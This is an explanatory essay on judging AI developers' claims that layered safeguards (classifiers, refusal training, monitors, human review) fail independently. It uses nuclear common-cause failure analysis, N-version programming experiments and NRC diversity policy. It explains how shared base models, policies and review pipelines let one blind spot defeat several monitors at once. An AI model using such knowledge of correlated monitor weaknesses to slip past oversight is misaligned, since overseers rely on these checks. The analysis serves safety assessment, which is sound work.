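# When regulators should accept AI developers' claims that safeguards are independent

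## What does it mean to say that safeguards are independent?

A safeguard is any measure for preventing or limiting harm from an AI system. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, monitors that track its behaviour, and people who review suspicious cases. All of these fail some of the time, so developers use several at once, which engineers call defence in depth. Developers argue that the combination is much safer than any single safeguard, because all of them would have to fail on the same occasion for harm to occur.

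OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles online by July 2025, gives the argument in its usual form. It describes layering defences so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur", and names aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as models. OpenAI still reasoned this way in 2026, when it rebuilt its safety system for a long-running model around defence in depth, together with monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

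OpenAI's sentence is literally true of any safeguards applied in sequence, even if they all miss exactly the same requests. It is an argument for safety only if we also assume that a request that gets past one safeguard will probably not get past the next. OpenAI comes close to stating this assumption when it writes that each safeguard has "unique strengths and gaps".

Nuclear regulators reason in nearly the same words. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, use *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) to review digital safety equipment. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* describes a plant's successive "echelons of defense", "all of which would need to be defeated" before the public came to unacceptable harm, and warns that one shared failure could affect several echelons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes independence in its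 definition of defence in depth. Its 2022 glossary describes the levels of protection as "consecutive and independent" and their independent effectiveness as "a necessary element".

### Three claims under one word

Someone who calls two safeguards independent may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the safeguards are separate components, so a breakdown in one does not spread to the other. The IAEA defines independent equipment in this sense, as equipment that can do its job whatever happens to other equipment and despite the effects of the event it exists to deal with. A fire alarm whose only cable runs through the room it protects fails the second condition, because a fire there could destroy the cable. Separate components provide redundancy if each can do the same protective job. An inspector can often check from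 a drawing whether components are separate.

A stronger claim is that the safeguards have different causes of failure. Two thermometers from one faulty batch are separate components, but both read low. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure, or CCF. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) divides a CCF into a cause and a coupling mechanism that exposes several components to it. In the thermometer example, the manufacturing fault is the cause, and buying both from one batch is the coupling. The NRC staff distinguish CCFs from cascades, in which one random breakdown causes other equipment to fail. Physical separation protects well against cascades but does nothing about a flaw that was in every component from the start.

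The usual remedy for shared causes of failure is diversity, which means deliberately making safeguards differ in design, technology, data, people or principle. Some differences add little protection. In the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a committee of scientists and engineers advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to rely on different programming languages, different design teams or different vendors' equipment ("nameplate" diversity). Different teams can still build the same flaw into their safeguards if they work from the same mistaken requirement.

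The strongest claim is statistical. Two safeguards are statistically independent if the probability that both fail equals the product of their separate failure probabilities:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

Two safeguards are statistically independent if learning that one has failed does not change the probability that the other has failed. Their failure rates can be multiplied together only if this is true, and different causes of failure do not guarantee it. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are easy and neither safeguard ever misses one. The other 10% are hard, and each safeguard misses a tenth of those, for reasons unrelated to the other's. Each safeguard then misses 1 request in 100 overall, and multiplication predicts that both will miss 1 in 10,000. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, because both safeguards fail only on hard requests. Statistical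 independence therefore depends on the particular population of requests as well as on the safeguards. Two safeguards may be independent on ordinary traffic but not on requests from a skilled attacker.

Safeguards are fully independent if the failure of one neither causes another to fail nor makes another's failure more likely. This standard is demanding, and a diagram that shows the safeguards as separate components is far from enough to show that they meet it.

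### A reactor protection system

A reactor protection system detects dangerous conditions in a reactor and shuts it down or starts emergency cooling. A different system controls the plant during normal operation. The protection system rarely has to act, but when it does, it must work within seconds.

A nuclear reactor's protection system begins with sensors, which measure quantities such as the coolant's temperature and pressure and the neutron level in the core. In a common design, each important quantity has four sensors, and each sensor feeds one of four parallel divisions. A division is a complete copy of the protective equipment, with its own power supply and computer, often in its own room. The computer compares each reading with a fixed limit, and if a reading crosses that limit, the division votes for shutdown. Voting logic counts the votes, and under a two-out-of-four rule, any two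 are enough. In many reactors, the logic then cuts power to the mechanisms that hold up the neutron-absorbing control rods, which fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. Similar logic starts the emergency cooling pumps.

The voting rule guards against two opposite errors. If one division stops working, the other three can still supply two votes. If one division gives a false alarm, its single vote does not shut down a healthy plant. *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* (Wyman and Johnson, 1997) describes an event at the South Texas plant in which two votes did trigger a shutdown. Channel IV was already registering a shutdown vote because of maintenance when a software error made channel II calculate a coolant temperature of 568°F (298°C) instead of the actual 530°F (277°C). With two votes, the system ordered a shutdown. Nobody was in danger, because the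 reactor had not yet started up for the first time and the error was in the safe direction. Wyman and Johnson, engineers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, add that similar errors in the unsafe direction are certainly possible.

The design protects extremely well against broken parts. Suppose, for illustration, that each division fails to vote 1 time in 100 and that these failures are unrelated. The system fails when at least three divisions fail together, which happens about once in 250,000 demands. Wyman and Johnson point out that even when hardware shares a weakness, differences in manufacture, environment and use tend to spread the failures over time. Staff then have a chance to repair the first before the last occurs. The NRC observed in NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 method for analysing protection systems, that shared failures in the older analog equipment could usually be attributed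 to slow processes such as corrosion.

Software takes that advantage away. The four computers run copies of one program and receive nearly the same readings at nearly the same moment, so they follow the same path through the code. If that path contains a defect, all four reach it together, and a fifth copy would too. The defect was in every copy from the day of installation, so no part has to break for this to happen. Good manufacturing doesn't help and may even do harm because, as Wyman and Johnson remark, strict quality control makes the units more alike, including in their flaws.

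At the Turkey Point plant in Florida, several redundant controllers were supposed to connect emergency equipment to the backup diesel generators in the right order. The controllers tested themselves periodically and were meant to stop the test if a demand came, but a defect in the program prevented this. When a demand did come, all the controllers were in self-test, and none of them resumed normal operation. Fortunately, the demand was itself part of a test.

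More testing reduces the number of such defects but does not rule them out, because the NRC staff hold that nobody can fully test a digital system unless its design is relatively simple. The problem also occurs outside reactors. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) uses past accidents and incidents to show that software is particularly prone to failing in this way.

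### A typical set of AI safeguards

AI safeguards mostly operate in sequence, whereas the four divisions of a reactor operate in parallel. For example, when a user asks a chatbot how to make a poison, the request may first go through an input classifier, typically a smaller model trained on labelled examples to score text for signs of harm. If the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the request.

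If not, the request reaches the main model, whose training is the next safeguard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. In a variant, an AI evaluator rates the answers using a written set of principles. Either way, developers hope the model will decline to explain the poison.

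If the model answers anyway, an output classifier, which scores the text as the model produces it, can stop the answer partway. A monitor then looks for patterns across a whole conversation or account, perhaps hours later, and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers, who can close the account. Where the model acts as an agent, running code or using other software, a monitor may also score each action and hold some for approval. Information security is another layer, because a thief with a copy of the model could run it without any classifiers. OpenAI lists several kinds of safety training, along with monitoring after release, information security and open-source intelligence gathering.

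This arrangement is closer to a reactor's successive echelons than to its four divisions. The safeguards differ in kind, their outputs are not put to a vote, and one working safeguard may be enough. This provides some diversity, but different components can still fail from a common cause. If the classifiers and the refusal training both use the definition of harm in one written policy, neither covers a danger that the policy omits. If a developer builds the assistant, the classifier and the monitor by further training of one base model, all three may inherit its blind spots. Developers have practical reasons to reuse models. Dung and Mai cite evidence that AI feedback works even when the evaluator and the model under training start as the same model, and OpenAI reports using GPT-4 both to develop its content policy and to make moderation decisions.

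Human review can fail to meet even the most modest claim of independence, which is that the safeguards are separate. Reviewers who see only the cases that the monitor flags cannot catch what it misses, so a developer who counts them as an extra layer against those misses is counting one safeguard twice.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

If two safeguards each miss 1 harmful case in 100 and their failures are statistically independent, the probability that both miss a given harmful case is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

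If 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both, that cause produces joint failures in 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of cases. Each safeguard's remaining failures, at a rate of 0.009, still coincide by chance in 0.009² = 0.000081 of cases. The total is 0.001081, or about 1 in 930, which is almost eleven times the 0.0001 obtained by multiplying the two safeguards' failure rates. Each safeguard still fails in 0.01 of cases, so a test of either one alone would give the same result as before.

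Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, β. If q is the probability that each safeguard fails, then to a close approximation

P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The βq term is the probability that a shared cause defeats both safeguards, and the squared term is the probability that both fail by coincidence. Because q is small, its square is much smaller, so βq soon accounts for nearly all of the probability that both fail as β rises. If q is 1 in 100, the two terms are about equal when β is only 1%. The table extends the calculation to a third safeguard with the same failure rate and the same shared weakness.

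| Shared fraction (β) | Two safeguards both miss | Three safeguards all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

At a beta factor of 10%, the third safeguard adds almost no protection. The reactor with four divisions has the same problem. If a tenth of each division's failures come from a defect common to all four, the system fails about once in 1,000 demands, compared with once in 250,000 without the defect. Improving the individual safeguards reduces failures but widens the gap between the claimed figure and the true one. Two safeguards that each miss 1 case in 1,000 would together miss 1 in a million if they were independent, but about 1 in 9,900 with a beta factor of 10%.

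Dung and Mai consider ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are fully independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing. Even a beta factor of 10%, meaning that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all ten, makes them fail together in about 1 in 100 cases. That is a hundred million times as often as with full independence.

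The beta factor is crude because it uses one number for every kind of shared cause, and the simple formula assumes that a shared cause always defeats all the safeguards at once. The 10% used here is an illustration, and only measurement can show how much the failures of actual AI safeguards overlap. For hardware, engineers can estimate beta from maintenance records or from scored checklists of design and operating practice. Estimating it for software is harder. Shorthill and colleagues adapt the method by looking for attributes that could make redundant programs fail together, but the NRC staff holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these shared failures are.

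### Why reactors

A regulator assessing a claim that safeguards are independent would want to know beta, the fraction of a safeguard's failures that share a cause with failures of the others. Nobody can estimate beta for software with much confidence. Nuclear regulators faced this difficulty decades ago. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, places the nuclear industry at the forefront of work on these shared failures and dates the first guideline on modelling them to 1975.

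Reactors are worth studying for how regulators made decisions, as well as for the technical methods. When companies applied to install digital protection systems, regulators had to approve or refuse them without a trustworthy failure rate for the software. They therefore had to write down what would count as proof, in a policy that the NRC's commissioners settled in 1993 and in the review guidance that followed. Because they could not determine how likely the shared failure was, they assumed it would happen and asked what it would do to the plant.

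## Why did nuclear regulators stop treating duplicated software as independent?

American regulators were already worried about shared failures when protection systems were still analog. In early 1969, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the NRC took over in 1975, asked the reactor manufacturers to examine their designs systematically for CCFs, which most documents of the period call common-mode failures.

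Two years later, the AEC issued its General Design Criteria, the basic requirements for American reactors, and admitted that the list was incomplete. One gap concerned "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems, a phrase the NRC staff still quote in their review guidance. Applicants had to consider these failures anyway. Criterion 22 requires designers to use techniques such as functional diversity "to the extent practical". A protection system has functional diversity if, for example, it can detect a coolant leak from either falling pressure in the reactor or rising pressure in the building around it. Criterion 26 requires two separate systems for controlling the chain reaction, with different design principles. Neither criterion explains how an applicant could show that two systems differ enough.

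Nuclear plants had already experienced shared hardware failures. At the Salem plant, the breakers that shut down the reactor depended on a spring mechanism that lacked the lubrication it needed. Wyman and Johnson explain that every breaker had the same mechanism, so none of them would open on low voltage. Several boiling-water reactors had trouble with a tank that must have room for water when the control rods move into the core. Poor drainage or a faulty air supply could leave the tank partly full, and in one case 76 of 185 supposedly independent rods did not go all the way in. The designers had assumed that losing the air supply would leave the system in a safe state, but had not allowed for a partial loss.

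In March 1979, the NRC published NUREG-0493, an assessment of the protection system in a standard Westinghouse design called RESAR-414. It introduced the kind of analysis that reactor applicants still perform. The analyst assumes that a shared failure has happened and looks for places where no different equipment remains to do the job. Between 1991 and 1993, an NRC contractor applied the method to three new designs from General Electric and Westinghouse, and ABB Combustion Engineering applied it to its own new design, System 80+. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) rewrote NUREG-0493 for general use. It explains that the analyst does not begin with a list of possible software errors because compiling one would be "impossible on any relevant human time scale" and is also unnecessary, since many different errors have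 the same effect on the plant.

### Writing the program several times

Identical copies of a program share every defect, so an obvious remedy is to write the program more than once. In N-version programming, N teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other. The versions run in parallel, and the system takes the majority answer. The best-known advocate was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who conjectured that independent teams would rarely make errors that coincided. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 cases, independently of one another, at least two would fail together in only about three cases in a million.

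Engineers had already begun to rely on separately written programs failing independently. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. Others had proposed the same for a fast breeder reactor's shutdown system. Some advocates argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. But nobody had tested the assumption of independence in a way that allowed a statistical conclusion.

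In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary missile defence system. Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. For each case, it produced 241 true-or-false results, the last of which was the launch decision.

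Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to give the programs a fair chance of failing independently. They rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that had caused difficulties in an earlier study, and they told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

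Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. Because the cases represented unusual radar events, they estimated that a million of them corresponded to about twenty years of operation.

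Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in 9,656 cases, or just under 1%. On average, a version failed in about 7 cases in 10,000. At these individual failure rates, independent versions would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, roughly ten times as many. In two of them, eight versions failed at once.

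The statistical test is simple. Let pᵢ be the measured failure rate of version i. If the versions are independent, the probability that none fails on a given case is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

A similar sum gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, and the probability that two or more fail is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. If K is the number of joint failures in n cases, then

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

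is the distance between the observed and expected numbers, in standard deviations. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Knight and Leveson obtained 100.51.

They also looked for the faults responsible and found 45. About half involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of a computer. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. One program with this fault failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another program with the same fault failed.

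Knight and Leveson suspected that the students' programs shared faults because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most difficulty, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. The students could hardly have copied from one another, since the shared faults first identified all involved versions from both universities.

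### The dispute over the experiment

Over the next few years, Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming as UCLA practised it. They said that the student programmers had followed no common development standard, that the 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the specification was only six pages long. Avizienis and Lyu pointed to a UCLA study in which teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

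Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that the UCLA group had counted the wrong thing. A voter compares outputs, so the relevant test is whether versions fail on the same input, and the UCLA papers reported no such test. Versions can fail together even when their faults are not identical. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, some of the faults that coincided were in parts of the programs with no obvious connection to each other. They added that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ.

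In a replication, a NASA team that included Kelly ran 20 versions, developed through a process much like UCLA's, on 921,000 cases. Eckhardt and colleagues describe this work in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*. They also rejected independence, which makes it hard to attribute the original result to careless methods. All these programmers were students, however, and Knight and Leveson conceded that professionals might produce different results, although not necessarily fewer joint failures. In their experiment, a program by a student with more than ten years of professional experience failed together with one by a student who had none.

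Joseph's objection to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure was stronger than they acknowledged. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if most versions make similar errors. They replied that a system provides no service if most of its versions fail, regardless of how they fail. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. In Gothenburg, the signals turn red if the two programs disagree, so a disagreement is inconvenient but not dangerous. A reactor can also shut down if its programs disagree, but the NRC staff treat the unneeded operation of other safety equipment as a hazard in itself.

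In the UCLA data, the 82 faults found before acceptance included one identical pair, and the five found by later testing also included one. These numbers are small, but they fit Knight and Leveson's 1986 suggestion that testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leaves those that many programmers make, perhaps because the people who write the tests overlook the same things. A later study of eight versions by Shimeall and Leveson also found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures. If this is generally true, testing makes each version more reliable but raises beta, the shared fraction of the failures that remain.

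Voting still made the software more reliable. In the original experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a vote among three, a nearly twentyfold improvement. For the NASA team's versions, it fell from 0.006 to 0.0002. But if the original 27 versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001, a more than 600-fold improvement. Knight and Leveson said that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independence, especially where lives depend on it, but they never said that the technique should not be used.

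### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a general explanation of why programs might fail together even if their programmers never met. They treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that competent people might write from one specification. For any input x, θ(x) is the fraction of these programs that fail on x. This fraction is close to zero for easy inputs and higher for tricky ones. Eckhardt and Lee called it the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers usually call it the difficulty function.

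On any particular input, two versions drawn separately do fail independently, so the probability that both fail on x is θ(x)². But the versions will face many inputs, some easy and some hard, so we have to average over them:

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over the inputs that occur in use, and Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. If the versions failed independently, only the squared term would remain. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise, so versions written separately in the same way can at best match independence, and they do worse whenever difficulty varies.

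The earlier example of easy and hard requests worked in this way, and the prediction falls proportionally further short as hard inputs become rarer. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on half of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs, and independence predicts that two will fail together on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs and a hundred times the prediction. The variance accounts for nearly all of that 0.25%. Once one version has failed, we know that the input is hard, and the chance that the other has failed too rises from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2.

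Voting does even worse in this example. On a hard input, at least two of three versions fail with probability 3 × 0.5² × 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.5, the same as for one version, so the two extra programs don't reduce the risk. If each version failed on 60% of the hard inputs, the majority would fail on about 65% of them, and a single version would be safer. Eckhardt and Lee therefore gave a condition under which several versions are better than one.

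Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989), changed one assumption and got a more hopeful answer. Eckhardt and Lee draw both versions from a single population. Littlewood and Miller let the developers use two different methods, A and B, each with a difficulty function of its own. An input that defeats most programs made by method A may then be easy for programs made by method B. The probability of joint failure becomes

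P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

With two different methods, the covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both, zero if there is no relation, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than if they were independent, which is impossible with a single method because a variance cannot be negative.

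Suppose, in the earlier example, that each method has its own 1% of hard inputs and that a version still fails on half of them. The chance that both versions fail on the same input then depends on how much the two sets overlap.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25% of inputs |
| 10% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.0025%, as independence predicts |
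| 0% | never |

If A and B fail independently, only 1% of the inputs that are hard for A will also be hard for B, because 1% of all inputs are hard for B. With an overlap of 10%, which most engineers would probably regard as very good diversity, A and B fail together ten times as often as multiplying their failure rates predicts.

Littlewood and Miller also showed mathematically that using different development methods can reduce the chance of joint failure. If two programs written with method A are as likely to fail together as two written with method B, then a pair with one of each is no more likely to fail together. A developer with no reason to prefer either method should therefore use both. The developer can't use the model to predict how much this will help, because nobody can measure how difficult every input will be for programs that don't exist yet.

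The model helps explain which differences are worth having. A second team working from the same specification has to solve the same hard cases, while a system that monitors a different physical quantity has different ones. The functional diversity in the AEC's Criterion 22 is the second kind of difference.

### The experiment with AI programmers

Two groups have recently repeated this research with AI systems instead of students as the programmers. AI makes extra versions cheap to produce and lets researchers vary the programmer at will.

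In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used the original launch interceptor specification. They combined five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On one million cases, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The 13 Pascal versions had 419 joint failures, compared with about 3 expected. The most common mistake was again geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Versions from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

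Ron and colleagues are nevertheless enthusiastic about voting. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million for single versions to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, caused more than half of the single-version failures, and much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. The experiment also used only one task, and the models probably shared much of their training text.

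Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader study, with twelve mostly older or smaller models and 224 programming problems. They compared the benefit of voting with the benefit expected if failures were independent. Groups of three versions achieved 43% of that expected benefit and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions had much less effect than changing the model. Failures overlapped even more on boundary cases, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues calculated the expected benefit as if all tests in a problem were equally hard, so we would expect a shortfall like this under Eckhardt and Lee's model.

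### From an analog backup to the four points

By 1991, vendors were asking the NRC to approve reactors with digital protection systems, and the staff had to say what they would accept. They set out their concerns to the Commission that year in SECY-91-292. According to the summary in the staff's 1993 policy paper, SECY-93-087, existing regulations did not deal adequately with shared software errors. The main protections against such errors were quality and diversity, and the staff intended to require some diversity, "such as a reliable analog backup".

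A draft policy of June 1992 called for a backup that did not use computers. *System 80+ Diversity for Digital Instrumentation Systems* (Brinkman, 1992) explains the corrections that ABB Combustion Engineering sent back. The company wanted to replace "non-computer based" with "simple, proven" because it thought the NRC should specify what a backup must do and let the designer choose the hardware. It also wanted the backup to provide "adequate" rather than "equivalent" protection, and it asked permission to demonstrate this with best-estimate methods, which use realistic assumptions instead of deliberately pessimistic ones.

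In the final paper, sent to the Commission in April 1993, the staff made some concessions to industry. They accepted the word "adequate" and allowed digital backups that the same failure would not affect. But they kept the principle, reporting a consensus among software experts that safety-critical software needed a backup not based on software, because software reliability was hard to quantify. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, agreed that there was no accepted way to quantify it, and its own requirements for new reactors included hardwired manual controls. EPRI also presented its views on the staff's paper to the commissioners in person on 10 June (Chilk, 1993, *Staff Requirements*).

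The Commission decided on 21 July 1993. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* gives the decision as four points, which remained the basis of American policy until the Commission expanded them in 2023. In substance:

1. The applicant must assess the defence in depth and diversity of the proposed system, and show that it has dealt adequately with vulnerabilities to common-mode failure.
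2. The applicant must analyse each postulated common-mode failure together with each event in the plant's accident analysis, using best-estimate methods, and must show adequate diversity for every event.
3. If a postulated failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one. The applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to disable the diverse means. A non-safety system will do if it is good enough for the task.
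4. The main control room must have displays and controls with which operators can monitor the plant and start critical safety functions by hand. These must be independent of the safety computers and different from them.

Under the third point, identical divisions running the same program do not count as a diverse means of protecting against a defect in it. The applicant must also explain why it considers the backup different enough from the main system, so the NRC does not have to prove that the two would fail together.

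The Commission approved the staff's proposal only in part. It ruled that common-mode failures were beyond the design basis, the set of accidents that a plant's designers must fully provide for. It also concluded that applicants could analyse these failures with best-estimate methods, which use realistic assumptions. A plant that would exceed its limits under pessimistic assumptions may stay within them under realistic ones, so the decision could significantly reduce the extra equipment an applicant needed.

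It also deleted the words "safety-grade" from the fourth point. Safety-grade equipment must meet the strictest design and testing standards, and the commissioners saw no reason to require it for the manual controls when the third point allowed a non-safety system as the diverse means. The NRC's reprint of the decision still includes the deleted words in the fourth point, and the instruction to remove them appears a few lines below. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), an expert group that advises the Commission, confirmed the deletion in a letter about a later revision.

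Finally, the staff had written several paragraphs on how to build the manual controls, including a requirement to connect them at the lowest practical level, downstream of the safety software. The Commission called this "highly prescriptive and detailed" and reduced it to general guidance, to be applied case by case. The Commission's version of the second point also omits three limits the staff had proposed: the core must stay in a shape that water can cool, and neither the primary coolant boundary nor the containment may fail.

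Classifying these failures as beyond the design basis was the most debatable of the changes. The NRC's glossary uses the term for accidents that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they "were judged to be too unlikely". The NRC staff acknowledge that traditional analysis cannot predict how likely a shared software failure is, so nobody could check this judgement against a measured rate. An accident may also produce the unusual conditions that trigger a hidden software defect, in which case the two events are not independent either. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that they are extremely unlikely to happen together just because each is rare. The second point guards against this mistake by making the applicant assume that the failure and the accident happen together.

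### The review of 1997

By the mid-1990s, few people in the American nuclear industry saw N-version programming as a solution. Wyman and Johnson gave two reasons in 1997. Maintaining several versions of the software was expensive, and all the versions depended on the same requirements. They wrote that mistakes in requirements caused much more trouble than mistakes in code. Knight and Leveson had used a carefully corrected specification, so their experiment hardly measured this source of joint failure. A real project would face it in addition to the source they did measure, which was that separate programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

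The National Research Council's review of digital systems in nuclear plants appeared in the same year. Leveson was a member of the committee, so its conclusions are not entirely independent of the experiment. The committee supported the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's basic position that regulators should assume a common-mode software failure could happen and should require diversity.

The committee disagreed with how the NRC staff judged whether two systems were diverse. It thought that digital systems with different functions could provide useful diversity, but that different hardware or operating systems might be effective only where designers had also shown functional diversity. It told the NRC not to rely on different programming languages, design teams or vendors, which it said prove neither that failures are independent nor that they are dependent.

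The committee also concluded that there was no generally applicable way to evaluate the diversity of two programs that perform the same function. Even using different algorithms did not establish that the programs would fail independently. The committee advised the NRC to reconsider funding research into measuring diversity. The NRC nevertheless published a method for scoring diversity in 2010, but it warns in its current guidance that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score should not be an applicant's only justification.

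## What must a reactor applicant show to rule out a shared software failure?

The easiest way for an applicant to deal with a shared software failure is to rule it out, which the NRC staff call eliminating it "from further consideration". The applicant's case must be strong enough that nobody needs to work out what the failure would do to the plant, but it does not have to prove that the failure is impossible.

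Revision 9 of *Branch Technical Position 7-19* gives applicants four ways to rule out a shared software failure. The applicant can show that the system contains enough diversity, that tests have covered everything the system can do, or that some other technical measure deals with the failure. For less important systems, a qualitative argument that the failure is unlikely may be enough. An applicant who cannot rule the failure out can provide a diverse backup, show that the plant would cope, or show that the failure adds little risk.

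Applicants may depart from this guidance, but they must identify the differences and explain how their alternative meets the regulations.

### Which systems need a full assessment

Reviewers first check how the applicant has ranked the system by its importance to safety. Safety-related equipment is the official class with the strictest standards. It gets the top rank if losing its function could seriously weaken the plant's protection, as with a reactor protection system. The middle rank is for safety-related equipment with a supporting role and for other equipment that still contributes significantly to safety. This rank includes backups that the safety report counts towards the plant's diversity. Everything else gets the bottom rank.

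The staff compare the system that shuts down the reactor with a chiller that cools the control room. Both are safety-related. But if the chiller fails, the operators can control the temperature with other equipment or procedures, and they can shut down the plant if they need to. The shutdown system therefore needs a more rigorous assessment.

A system in the top rank always needs a detailed D3 assessment. A system in the bottom rank doesn't need one if it isn't connected to anything more important and the applicant shows that its failure would not harm a safety function or leave the plant in a state that staff could not reasonably deal with. The applicant must also consider what would happen if the system operated when it shouldn't.

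Reviewers assess connected systems by the standard for the most important of them, so a connection can raise a system's rank. If the shutdown signal can reach its destination only through ordinary control equipment, everything on that path goes in the top rank. An applicant therefore can't avoid scrutiny by giving part of a vital job to equipment that looks unimportant.

### Dividing the system into blocks

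The next task is to find where a shared failure could do damage. In the method Preckshot wrote for the NRC in 1994, the analyst redraws the system as connected blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures can credibly be expected to stay inside it. Computers and local networks are typical blocks.

Measures such as physical separation, shielding and separate power supplies make it fairly easy to stop electrical faults from spreading between blocks. Software faults are harder to contain, because one program can make another fail by sending it data it can't handle, or by sending nothing while the other waits. Preckshot therefore looks for features such as one-way communication, no shared memory, and checks on all incoming data. He is sceptical that an operating system can keep two programs on one computer independent, because this relies on the operating system working properly.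 If an applicant cannot show that a fault would stay inside a block, the analyst merges that block with the others the fault could affect.

In Preckshot's method, every block includes some hardware. The NRC staff now also allow a block to be a piece of software, such as a shared voting routine, so the analyst can treat a defect in the routine as a failure of every function that uses it.

The analyst then decides which blocks are alike. Preckshot treats two blocks as identical unless the chance of a shared failure is acceptably low, and he warns that nobody may multiply the failure probabilities of identical blocks. The rest of the analysis goes as follows:

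1. Choose a set of identical blocks and assume that all of them fail at once, in every division.
2. Give their outputs the most harmful values that are credible. Any value may be credible if only software connects the inputs to the outputs.
3. Assume that all the other blocks work correctly, including when they respond to false signals from the failed ones.
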